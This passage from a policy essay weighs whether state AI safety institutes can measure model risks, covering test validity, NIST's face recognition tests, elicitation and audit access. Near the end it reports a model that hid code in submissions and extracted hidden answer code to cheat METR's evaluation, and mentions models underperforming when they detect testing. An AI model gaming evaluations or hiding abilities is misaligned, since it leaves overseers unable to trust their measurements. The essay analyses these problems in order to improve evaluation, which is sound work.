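Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument about biological weapons. Information on making pathogens is already on the internet, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Someone seeking help with those steps would mostly ask general questions about biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of refusing terrorists. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help with disinformation. They cited research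 which found that true but misleading content on social media affected vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

They recognised exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also said their argument was mainly about misuse and applied less strongly to accidents and several other failures. It therefore has less force against a test like Apollo's trading agent, where the worry was what the model did without being asked to break the law.

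Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either were unhelpful. This is right, but it doesn't settle which safeguards belong where. Much depends on what the model contributes. Testing the model adds little if it writes an email that any fluent speaker could write. But if it can find a weakness in a computer system, break in and cover its tracks, its ability is a large part of the danger, and a test of the model can detect that ability.

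Narayanan and Kapoor largely accepted this. They thought red-teamers should give early warning of new things attackers can do with a model, rather than test whether people can misuse it, since they always can. Their example was a model that could carry out a whole cyber-attack, from researching the victim on social media to concealing the evidence. With early warning, defenders could prepare, mostly by improving defenses outside the model, such as email scanners.

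Narayanan and Kapoor wanted third parties to lead this work because developers had a reason to avoid it. A company that built the strongest attack it could with its own model might find no way to prevent it, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway. Outsiders had better incentives, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted that until recently much of the evidence on language models and biological risk had come from groups backed by a few funders in the effective altruism movement. They also pointed to the House letter's concerns about scientific standards.

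A state institute fits their description of a good tester fairly well, since it sells no model and is publicly funded. Their essay is a strong argument against official verdicts on whether a model is safe, and a fairly good one for an official body that warns people about new kinds of attack.

### What experts told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute reached a similar position in *Under the radar?* (2024), after interviewing 16 experts from AI companies, evaluation firms, universities and civil society between January and April that year. It concluded that evaluations alone could not determine whether a model or the products built on it were safe in real-world conditions. They had to be used alongside other measures, such as reporting incidents and monitoring products after release.

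Many interviewees found it hard to say what a test result meant for a model's performance in actual use. The version evaluators test may also differ from the one people use, because a customer who trains the model further can override its safeguards. Most of the tests the institute found dealt with text, and most of the risks they covered were forms of bias. Testers could hardly reproduce effects on an economy or a culture.

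The experts disagreed about whether research would solve these problems. One academic who develops evaluations was pessimistic about using them for regulation, saying that even the people building them did not know what it meant to quantify a model's behaviour. Others expected progress but thought it would require a much better theory of how these models work.

They also disagreed about aviation. One interviewee thought the comparison failed because an aircraft's hazards are specific and fairly easy to identify. Another thought it offered a solution. Regulators certify each type of aircraft separately, and evaluators could likewise test AI for a particular application and look only for problems that matter there. This would make the tests far more meaningful. But it would work badly for a dangerous ability that users could draw on in almost any application, which is why Shevlane and colleagues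 had wanted to examine the model itself.

The institute thought exploring risks to inform policy was the most viable use of evaluations at the time, followed by investigating a particular model or company, and then licensing models before release. Sixteen interviews are a small basis for this ranking, but the order makes sense because each use requires more of the tests than the one before. The institute was confident that people could overcome many of the problems with enough effort. Its doubts about the tests led it to ask for more state involvement, with governments investing in the science and giving regulators power to block unsafe products.

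The Ada Lovelace Institute had also reported in an earlier article that many evaluators thought current practice served companies better than regulators or the public. Companies concentrated on performance and on problems that might damage their reputation. In the pharmaceutical industry, by contrast, regulators decide what evidence a company must produce.

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee had already recommended, in *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023), that the United States lead in assessing whole AI systems as well as models, and in measuring their effects on people and society. The committee treated the narrowness of model testing as something the institute could correct.

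An opinion article from the research programme AlgoSoc (2023) was much more hostile. It described the Bletchley summit as a wrong turn that increasingly looked like "safety washing", and blamed faulty and dangerous assumptions behind the focus on the most advanced models. Unlike most of the other criticisms, this one counts against founding an institute, at least one built around such models. It rests on the assumptions that official attention is limited and that tests of future dangers would draw it away from the ordinary work of making products safe. Britain and the United States could have reduced that risk by giving existing regulators more money and powers at the same time.

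### Limits that better tests would not remove

Shevlane and colleagues wanted compulsory audits, but they also listed limits to what evaluations could do, two of which would remain even if the science matured. First, a model's effects depend on the world around it. A later release might give it new tools, or society might prove less resilient than expected. Second, nobody can foresee every route to disaster, especially if a very capable model can find its own.

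Research could reduce the other limits, though it might never remove them. A model may have abilities that nobody has discovered, or may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Some abilities appear only in larger models, and others get worse before they get better as models grow, so small models can be a poor guide to large ones.

They described several ways testing could itself do harm. Someone could use a set of dangerous test questions to train a dangerous model, and the techniques testers use to draw out hidden abilities would also help criminals. News of a rival's results might make a company rush its own release. Evaluators might deceive or upset real people while running a test. In an extreme case, a test of whether a model could copy itself might end with the model doing so.

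Developers might also train their models specifically to pass the tests. Shevlane and colleagues compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars performed well in official tests and badly on the road. Models could also be trained on the tests by accident, if the questions ended up in their training data. The more a government's test mattered, the more tempted developers would be to train for it, so giving a test official authority could make it less accurate. Shevlane and colleagues suggested keeping some tests private.

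This advice conflicts with what the House members wanted. Open review would expose weak methods, but publishing the details could help attackers and let developers prepare for the test. An institute could ask a small group of cleared outside scientists to review its most sensitive work and publish the rest. The public would still have to trust that group, which is another reason for the institute to make modest claims about its results.

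### Setting standards instead of testing

Marc Warner, chief executive of Faculty AI, thought the British institute should avoid doing most of the testing itself. His company had helped the institute test safeguards. In a Guardian report (2024), he praised the institute's speed but warned that it could end up "on the hook" for checking a huge number of models and fall behind. He wanted it to write excellent standards for red-teaming that other governments and companies could follow. The British government replied that governments had a key role in testing and that its institute was already leading the effort.

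Warner was right about the institute's capacity. It could not test every new model, and companies were reportedly pressing it to work faster. He also had a commercial interest, because a firm like his could sell tests that met the new standards.

His proposal does much less to address the immaturity of the science. On Apollo's timeline, formal standards come only after years of trying out methods, and an official standard based on a poor test would spread its faults to every company that followed it. The institute could sensibly have started with rules of procedure. For example, evaluators could record every hint they give a model and check that the model is answering the questions before they report a bias score. But nobody could set a pass mark for biological or cyber risk. Even the procedural rules depended on experience, as Anthropic had discovered when it misread its own bias test, so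 the institute would have had to run a fair number of tests before it could write good standards.

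## The case for building an institute in order to build the science

Many people accepted most of the criticisms of the tests but saw them as the best reason to found an institute, since somebody had to improve the science. Even the House members who criticised the field described the American institute's work as an opportunity to help the field mature. MeriTalk reported that one of them, Jay Obernolte, later announced a bill to make the institute permanent.

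The UK government planned to develop better tests and might work on the "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do. It also planned to study what claims each test could support. This was probably the most useful part of the plan, since it could have settled what results like the microbiology scores meant.

Supporters gave five main reasons for a state body to do this work: some tests needed secret knowledge, outsiders could not check companies' results, companies underfunded methods that everyone could use, methods improved when evaluators tried them on new models, and governments needed staff who understood the results.

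### Secret knowledge and unchecked results

The UK government's claim that only governments could run tests related to national security was too strong, because Anthropic had already spent months testing its model with private biosecurity experts. But experts without access to classified information may not know which of a model's answers would help a weapons programme most.

A state body could also make it easier for testers and companies to work together. Anthropic asked governments for legal protection for companies that test models for these dangers, and for an agreed way to share sensitive findings. The UK institute considered developing secure methods for prompting and training models with sensitive data. These are good reasons for a state to test whether models can help with weapons and serious cyber-attacks, but they don't apply to tests of social bias, which don't require secret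 information.

Governments could have dealt with unchecked results more cheaply by making companies publish more. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, submitted to a US government agency in 2023, proposed requiring companies to disclose their evaluation methods and results. Outsiders could then have criticised the methods, but they would still have needed access to the model to repeat the tests.

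Government testers would have needed a lot of skill. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic expected the work to be straightforward but ended up providing full-time scientific and engineering help. Auditors usually withhold some details of their methods from the company so that it cannot influence the result. After reading ARC's final report, Anthropic realised that it could have helped ARC find worrying behaviour more effectively if it had known more about the approach. A state institute would face the same choice between withholding its methods from a company and using the company's knowledge of its model.

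### Tests as a shared good

Suppose a good test costs $1 million to build and would be worth $200,000 to each of ten developers. The industry would gain twice what it spent, but no single developer would recover the cost. If the builder publishes the test, its rivals can use it free, so each company has a reason to wait for another to build it. The public would benefit too, but companies don't count that benefit when deciding whether to build the test.

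In 2023 Anthropic could find no working public version of BBQ, a test of social bias that it had at first misread. Each company that wanted to run the test had to write its own software, which wasted effort and made the results harder to compare.

In October 2023, eight weeks before the House letter, Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a research organisation, testified to two subcommittees of the same committee. He argued in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* (Watney, 2023) that private companies naturally put less effort into understanding how models make decisions than into finding commercial uses for them. He added that companies tend to publicise or create benchmarks that make their models look good. Policymakers therefore had trouble agreeing on what current systems could do, let alone future ones.

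This is a strong argument for public money but a weaker one for an institute. Watney was asking for federal research funding, and companies and academics had built BBQ, BIG-bench and HELM without a government institute. They had more trouble maintaining tests than building them. HELM relied on volunteer engineers at a university and could take months to evaluate a new model.

Anthropic advised governments to fund one high-quality evaluation instead of ten poorer ones. It also wanted them to pay for maintaining tests as well as for research. Engineers would make existing tests easy to install, track different versions and check whether each test was still useful. Permanent staff are well suited to this work because it has to continue after a research project ends.

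### Learning by testing

Data & Society expected auditors to overcome many of their technical difficulties if they could experiment and learn from each other. Anthropic, for example, learned from working with ARC what an outside evaluator needed to know. An institute that tested several companies' models could apply such lessons from one test to the next, while each company would learn mostly from its own mistakes.

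Data & Society thought the main obstacles to auditing were economic and organisational. An independent auditor hired by a customer, for example, must persuade the developer to provide access to its data and model, which contracts and regulations rarely require. NIST could not force companies to cooperate, but it could write template agreements for others to adopt.

A weak point in the case for an institute is that Britain's had only companies' pledges to the prime minister to rely on. A company would probably find it harder to refuse a prime minister than a professor, but it could still refuse. To get the full benefit of learning by testing, the institute would have needed either legal powers or companies that kept their word.

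The UK government had more control over computing power. It promised the institute priority access to a national research facility that would include Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Watney told Congress that academics lacked the computing resources of large companies, and that efforts to involve academics in AI research would have limited effect until this changed.

### People who understand the results

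According to Anthropic, almost all the people skilled at red-teaming worked at private AI companies, so a minister who wanted a second opinion on a company's safety tests would have had few independent people to ask.

In April 2023, Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* proposed giving NIST $15 million more than it had received that year and 22 more AI posts, which would have doubled its AI staff. The new staff would have catalogued existing tests, investigated their validity and designed better ones. Congress had not fully met NIST's requests for AI funding since the agency's budget submission for 2020.

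Anthropic had an interest in this, because it builds models and public spending on tests would have saved it some work. But it also proposed compulsory outside red-teaming and a confidential government register of large training runs, both of which would have placed new demands on the company.

The need for expert staff is the most persuasive of the five reasons because it holds even if the science improves slowly. Government staff who knew the tests well could at least recognise a misleading result from a company, such as Anthropic's perfect scores on BBQ.

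### The face recognition precedent

Anthropic and Watney both wanted language models to have a system similar to NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, in which the agency compared commercial software for matching photographs of faces. A 2019 update to the US government's AI research strategy had already cited the face test as an example of testing that government could lead, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. may expand biometric and AI benchmarking as national strategy updated*.

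Developers sent finished face recognition software to NIST, which ran it on its own computers with photographs the developers had not seen. Organisations anywhere in the world could enter for free, and NIST published the results with each developer's name. The software could not contact an outside server or learn from the test photographs. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explained in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that a developer could normally submit only one program every four months, partly to limit how far it could adjust its software to suit the test.

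Before the main test, NIST checked that the software produced the same results on its computers as on the developer's. A similar check would probably have caught HELM's misleading results for Claude.

NIST also had to adapt its facial recognition tests to a fast-moving industry. It ran them every two to four years until companies asked for more frequent testing, and from 2017 it accepted software at any time, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

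### What the face tests measured and changed

Face recognition software can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photographs of different people. Most systems give each pair of photographs a similarity score and report a match if the score is above a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so the software's accuracy depends on how people use it.

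In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) reported results for 127 programs. To measure progress, they exactly repeated a 2013 test in which software searched for people in a database of 1.6 million. The best program in 2013 failed to put the right person at the top of its list in 4.1% of searches, compared with 0.23% for the best program in 2018. But with a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms rare, even the most accurate programs missed 10% to 20% of people in a database of 12 million.

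Grother and colleagues wrote that NIST's tests had "fostered improvements", but attributed the large gains after 2013 to deep neural networks, a kind of machine learning that replaced older methods. NIST had also tested between 2010 and 2013, when most active developers reduced their errors by only about 10%. So the tests measured progress better than they caused it, although a public ranking may have encouraged companies to adopt the new methods faster.

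The tests probably had more influence on the debate about racial bias. Two studies that were widely cited as evidence that face recognition was inaccurate for black women had tested software that guesses a person's gender, a different task. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested recognition itself, using 189 programs and 18.27 million government photographs. False-positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false-negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. With high-quality photographs, false positives were generally most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, but some programs developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that developers could reduce the differences.

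Anthropic wrote that NIST's reports pressured companies to improve their software and reduce bias, but it gave no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. The reports did at least give buyers and critics much better information about the software's flaws.

### Why faces were easier

NIST could check face recognition programs against official records, which nearly always show whether two photographs are of the same person. The records were accurate enough that clerical errors mattered only once the software was nearly perfect. By 2018, the best programs left the right person out of their top 50 candidates about as rarely as clerks mislabelled the photographs.

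Few tests of language models have such a good answer key. No official record shows whether a model's advice would have helped someone make a biological weapon, and nobody can ethically run the full experiment, so experts have to judge the advice, and they may disagree. But it is fairly easy to check whether a model has broken into a test computer, so the precedent applies much better to cyber tests than to tests of manipulation or biology.

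NIST also had access to millions of photographs from arrests and from visa and immigration applications. The photographs raised ethical problems because they included mugshots of minors accused of crimes, as Data & Society pointed out. Governments have no similar advantage in access to ordinary text, although they do have one in classified knowledge of weapons.

Keeping the test secret would be harder too. NIST could run face recognition software without any outside connection, but companies generally ran the leading language models on their own servers, so an evaluator who sent a model a secret question would also be sending it to the company. Evaluators would also have to find ways to elicit a model's full abilities, a difficulty NIST had avoided because it could run face recognition software without adapting it.

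The precedent shows that a government agency can run fair, respected tests of commercial AI for years and keep up with a changing industry. It is much weaker evidence that an agency can work out how to measure something when experts disagree about which answers are correct.

### Whether grants would have been enough

Governments could instead have given the money to universities, which already had experts in measurement. Academics could get access to some commercial models, as Stanford's researchers did when Anthropic let them test Claude for HELM. Grants could also pay for tests that no single company would build.

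Grants do much less than an institute to give a government its own experts or let it use secret information. They also require someone who can tell a good proposal from a bad one. The House members had raised this concern when they asked how NIST would choose whom to fund. An agency with few specialists would have to rely on the applicants' judgement.

NAIAC, the committee that advises the US President on AI, wrote that there was "much we need to learn" about evaluation and recommended that the American institute have full-time researchers and enough computing power to do original work. The institute would give grants and work with outside organisations, but would not rely solely on volunteers for sensitive or essential research. One of the committee's models was the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, which spent 83% of its budget on outside grants and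 11% on its own researchers.

A similar split would have suited AI evaluation. Universities could have done most of the research on general questions, such as how to establish what a test measures, while government staff ran secret tests, replicated important results and advised ministers. This would not have required a completely new organisation. In April, Anthropic proposed expanding NIST, and the US government put its institute there.

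### Pressure for early verdicts

A body that both develops tests and reports on products may come under pressure to judge those products before its methods are ready. The face tests show how this can happen even when the testers are careful. NIST stated that naming a product did not mean recommending it, and Grother and colleagues advised owners to test their own systems on their own photographs. Their tests also left out the people who decide whether the software's suggestions are right.

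Others still treated the results as final judgments on the technology. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, emphasised that the most accurate programs showed "undetectable" differences between groups, which it said called claims of inherent bias into question. Grother and colleagues had found differences in most of the programs they tested and described the programs without detectable differences in false positives as an exception. In a written statement to the US Commission on Civil Rights, Kinsey rejected a common claim that NIST's tests were enough to validate the technology for police use. Police often search with grainy images from security cameras, and nobody had published tests of the systems and photographs they used.

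Supporters of a larger role for NIST added to the pressure. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) acknowledged that the field lacked widely agreed methods for measuring AI risks. But its list of benefits from funding NIST included a market for certification and confidence within government that advanced systems were safe for the public. The money could have paid for useful research long before it could have delivered either benefit.

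Deadlines made this worse, because officials with 270 days to write guidelines have to publish something, even where researchers could usually say they need another year. NAIAC noted that much of America's AI strategy, including Biden's executive order, depended on what the institute produced. Data & Society also warned against using benchmarks to decide which products could enter the market, because companies would aim for a good score even if it was irrelevant to how people used the product.

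It makes more sense for one organisation to develop the tests and apply them to products, and to leave decisions about those products to someone else, as Britain did. Giving the two jobs to separate organisations would protect the researchers from some of the pressure, but they would learn less because they would no longer see their tests fail on new models. Britain's plan to study which claims each test could support would also help, because staff who had published a test's limits could point to them when a minister asked whether a model was safe.

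An institute could also use the immaturity of the science as an excuse for never reaching a conclusion. The UK government planned to fund its institute at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, if the institute could show that it still needed the money. It could always show this while the science was immature, so the condition did little to encourage progress. NIST could demonstrate progress in face recognition by repeating an old test on new software, but an evaluation institute would have to show that the tests themselves had improved, for example by checking how often later users found dangerous abilities that its evaluators had missed.

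## Whether evaluators could find out what a model was able to do

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the evaluators got it to perform close to the best it could. The value of government testing in 2023 therefore depended partly on how good evaluators were at drawing out that performance, which is called elicitation.

### How evaluators draw out an ability

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a test computer. The simplest method is to describe the computer and ask the model to get in. If the model fails, the evaluator can improve the prompt, for example by explaining the task in more detail, asking the model to reason step by step, or adding similar problems with their solutions.

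Changing the prompt takes little effort and can greatly affect a model's score. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), GPT-4 solved 33% of 480 abstract puzzles when the prompt contained detailed instructions and one solved example. In an earlier experiment with a simple prompt and no example, it scored 19% and 25%, depending on a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary.

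The evaluator can then give the model tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Software called scaffolding connects the tools to the model, stores its notes, returns error messages and prompts it to continue. In the TaskRabbit exercise, a researcher did much of this by hand.

Another method is to let the model make many attempts and keep the best one. This works well when people can recognise a success quickly. A hacker can see at once whether a password works and can ignore thousands of wrong ones, but someone trying to grow a pathogen might need weeks in a laboratory to test each set of instructions.

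Finally, the evaluator can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Kinniment and colleagues tried their autonomous tasks on a pre-release version of GPT-4 and on the version OpenAI launched after further training to make it more helpful and harmless. The launched version completed a few more tasks, so training meant partly to make the model safer may also have made it a more capable agent.

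Evaluators may also have to get past a model's safeguards, as ARC Evals did when its agents refused to continue. The UK AI Security Institute has used all these methods and tries to match its effort to the threat. Testing what a well-funded criminal group could do with a model requires specialised elicitation. For novices, the institute suggested taking prompts from recorded conversations between novices and models, since results from an expert's prompts would exaggerate what a novice could achieve.

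Evaluators usually treat a score as a lower bound on a model's ability, because a method they haven't tried might work better. But if they try hundreds of prompts and report the best score on the same questions, part of that score is luck, and it may overstate the model's ability. To avoid this, the UK AI Security Institute develops its methods on one set of tasks and measures results on another.

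A quick test can badly underestimate what a skilled person could get a model to do with a few days' work. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, published by the puzzle-solving competition ARC Prize (which has no connection with ARC, the evaluator), reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% in the organisers' baseline test. An entry by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who also used GPT-4o, scored 43% on the same partly private set of puzzles. Greenblatt wrote that he took about six days to reach this level, which he spent writing prompts with solved examples, finding better ways to describe the puzzles in text and making other adjustments.

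### What a hundred failures establish

Even if everyone used the same method, evaluators would have to make many more attempts than an attacker to rule out success. If each attempt had a 3% chance of succeeding, evaluators would still have about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row (0.97^100), so 100 failures don't rule out that rate. An attacker who also made 100 attempts at that rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

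The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of attempts.

| Evaluator's attempts, all failures | Highest success rate per attempt compatible with this, at 95% confidence | Chance that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

The evaluator would need about 5,800 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the attacker's chance was no higher than 5%. As a rule of thumb, evaluators need nearly 60 times as many attempts as the attacker will make. Automated tests can reach such numbers if each attempt is short and cheap, but expert red-teaming can't. The UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that its experts usually tested each scenario only once. At the same confidence level, a single failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%.

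These figures assume that each attempt has the same chance of success and that attackers learn nothing from their failures. Real attackers learn, although their failures may also alert the victim. A more serious problem is that the calculation covers only the method the evaluators used. If they ran the same poor prompt 10,000 times, they would know its success rate precisely but still know nothing about how well a better prompt would work. Evaluators with a limited budget would usually learn more by spreading their attempts across several methods, although they would measure each one less precisely.

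### How much the method mattered in 2023

In October 2023, Sclar, Choi and colleagues measured how much trivial changes to a prompt's layout affected a model's score (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*). They varied details such as capitalization, spacing, the punctuation between a label and its text, and whether answer options were marked with letters or Roman numerals. They kept the wording of the questions and the solved examples the same.

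Across more than 50 tasks and several models, accuracy differed by an average of about 10 percentage points between equivalent prompt layouts. The largest difference was 76 points, with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. Using larger models, adding more solved examples and training models to follow instructions did not remove the problem. With GPT-3.5, a commercial OpenAI model, the median difference was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

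Sclar and colleagues also found that a layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one of two sizes of LLaMA-2 led the other by at least two points, switching to another layout gave the other model a lead of at least two points about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a careful evaluator could have found strong evidence for either ranking. Testing every model with the same prompt therefore doesn't make a comparison fair, as Anthropic had already discovered with HELM.

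These experiments make a single score from a single prompt hard to trust. They don't establish that a model's ability to carry out a cyber-attack would vary by 76 points, because they covered multiple-choice and classification tasks and most of the models were much weaker than the best of 2023. Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting the range of scores across plausible layouts, which an institute could have started doing immediately. Their method for estimating that range cost less than $10 per task on average with GPT-3.5.

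Comparisons of the leading models had a similar problem. In December 2023, Google announced that its new Gemini Ultra had beaten GPT-4 on MMLU. Apollo Research pointed out that the result depended on a new way of prompting the model and choosing its answer. When each model instead produced 32 answers to every question and gave the most common one, GPT-4 scored higher. Days later, Microsoft published another prompting technique, which gave GPT-4 a score narrowly above Gemini Ultra's. The models had not changed, so which one led depended on the method used. If the companies that built these models could not settle which one was ahead on a multiple-choice test, a new institute had little hope of measuring the upper limit of a more complicated ability.

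### How much people could add after training

That month, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put the gains from many such techniques on one scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. For each technique, they estimated how much more computing power training would have needed for the model to reach the same score without it. If it would have needed five times as much, the technique had a "compute-equivalent gain" of five. Most of the techniques had gains above five, and some above 20.

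One example is AlphaCode, which solves programming problems by generating a large number of programs, rejecting those that fail the sample tests in the problem's description and submitting ten of the rest. A small version that generated a million programs per problem solved more problems than a version about 30 times its size that generated a thousand. The larger version had taken roughly 100 times as much computing power to train, so the extra attempts improved results more than that increase in training did.

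Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. On that basis, fine-tuning a similar model would typically cost less than $500,000 and might cost less than $5,000. Beyond the few companies that could afford to build such a model, many more groups could afford to improve one if they could train it further.

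Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and were not highly confident in each individual estimate. One of their calculations gave a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics test, and they considered some of these results implausibly high. Most techniques help with a narrower range of tasks than extra training does. For example, learning to use a calculator may greatly improve a model's arithmetic without making it better at biology.

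The broad finding is still hard to dismiss, because the gains were large across very different techniques and researchers were already combining them. It meant that a test before release could not settle what a model could do, since people might invent a better technique a month later. The UK AI Security Institute later suggested testing models again when developers add new tools or when outsiders find new ways to draw out abilities. Retesting would help with products a company can still change or withdraw, but much less with models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

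### What outsiders could do with a model

Many elicitation methods need the developer's cooperation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) called ARC's evaluation of the model preliminary. The report's safety assessment explicitly left out custom fine-tuning, one of the most powerful ways to bring out an ability.

OpenAI let its outside experts test an early version of GPT-4 with few safeguards, which made dangerous abilities easier to see. The report also notes that experts had trouble using the base model, the raw version before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. Access was therefore of limited use to people who lacked the skill to work with a base model.

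Much of that skill belonged to the developers, which is why Anthropic thought it could have helped ARC find more. This created a conflict of interest, because the people best able to reveal a dangerous ability worked for the company that would suffer most from the discovery. A state institute could hire some of them to reduce its dependence on developers, but its staff would still know less about a new model than the team that had just built it.

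In January 2024, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out what auditors can do with different kinds of access:

- With black-box access, they can send the model inputs and read its outputs.
- With grey-box access, they also see some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- With white-box access, they can examine all the model's internal workings and train it further.
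- With "outside-the-box" access, they can see information about how the developer built and tested the model, including its code, training data and internal evaluations.

As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had relied on black-box access and limited background information. Casper and colleagues considered this inadequate. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on a small number of harmful examples could remove almost all its safeguards. An auditor who couldn't fine-tune the model would miss what someone might do with a stolen copy or through a commercial fine-tuning service, which OpenAI already offered for GPT-3.5.

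Auditors with white-box access can also search for dangerous prompts more efficiently. They can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output and use the result to choose the next change, instead of guessing. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 this way on open models, then tried them on the commercial ones. Background information from the developer also saves time, because preparing to fine-tune a model well can take weeks or months of experiments that the developer has usually already done.

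White-box access might also provide evidence that a model lacks an ability, which failed attempts to elicit the ability cannot do alone. Casper and colleagues gave the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If another program could not predict from the model's internal workings whether a user was liberal or conservative, this would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of conversations without it. The researchers acknowledged that these techniques were imperfect, and nobody in 2023 could have used them to show that a leading model was unable to help with a biological attack.

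*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more favourable case for black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that testers can easily query an AI system repeatedly and that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than deeper access and works on any kind of model. The paper leaves open which situations call for deeper access.

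Evaluators arguably need at least as much access as the people they are worried about. Black-box access is enough to learn what an ordinary customer can get from a chatbot, if the evaluators are skilled and have time. It isn't enough if the danger comes from people who might steal the model or customers who can fine-tune it. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that stood to benefit from better access, but this doesn't weaken their technical argument.

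Companies legitimately worried that deeper access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues proposed letting auditors run their analyses through a controlled connection without copying the model, or having them work in secure rooms at the company. They compared the on-site work to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. Companies should be more willing to trust a state institute than a small non-profit, because governments have long experience of protecting secrets.

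By October 2024, the UK AI Security Institute was asking for much of this access. It wanted a version of each model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and a way to fine-tune the model. It also wanted the results of each company's internal evaluations and regular technical discussions with the company's testers, and it needed companies not to record its test questions. These requests came from a year of experience and suggest that the voluntary pledges of 2023 had left out much of what a good evaluation required.

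### Elicitation in 2026

Evaluators of closed models still depend heavily on companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR partnered with developers on 12 of them. The other three covered models that anyone could download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

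Scores still depend heavily on the effort people put into elicitation. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes tests of a downloadable Qwen model on a harder version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, with a 12-hour limit. The model averaged about 23% without the researchers' fine-tuning and 32% with it, not counting runs that scored below 10%. The original model scored 42% when ARC Prize tested it without the time limit. In another comparison, replacing one fine-tuned version with another in the same setup lowered the score from 44% to 29%. Bad fine-tuning can therefore make a model look less able, and an evaluator who fine-tunes a model once cannot assume that the result is close to the model's limit.

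Researchers have also studied deliberately hidden abilities by training a model to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password, then asking people without the password to recover the ability. Because the researchers know what they hid, they can measure how often each elicitation method finds it, which they can't do in ordinary evaluations. But the password may be easier or harder to get round than whatever makes a model underperform naturally, so the results don't transfer directly. A model might also underperform because it detects that it is being tested.

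Evaluators recently struggled to measure the ability of a model that did well by breaking the rules. METR's main measure of ability is the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to find out how METR would test the final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

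A model that steals the answer gives no direct evidence of whether it could have solved the problem, so METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

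Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

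METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR may well have been right, but much of its evidence came from the company whose model it was evaluating. An official institute in the same position would have to disclose that dependence as clearly as METR did.

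The difficulty arose even though OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual restrictions, the model's unedited written reasoning, and instructions for using OpenAI's own coding software. METR did not list fine-tuning as part of its access. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR said their review had not changed its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

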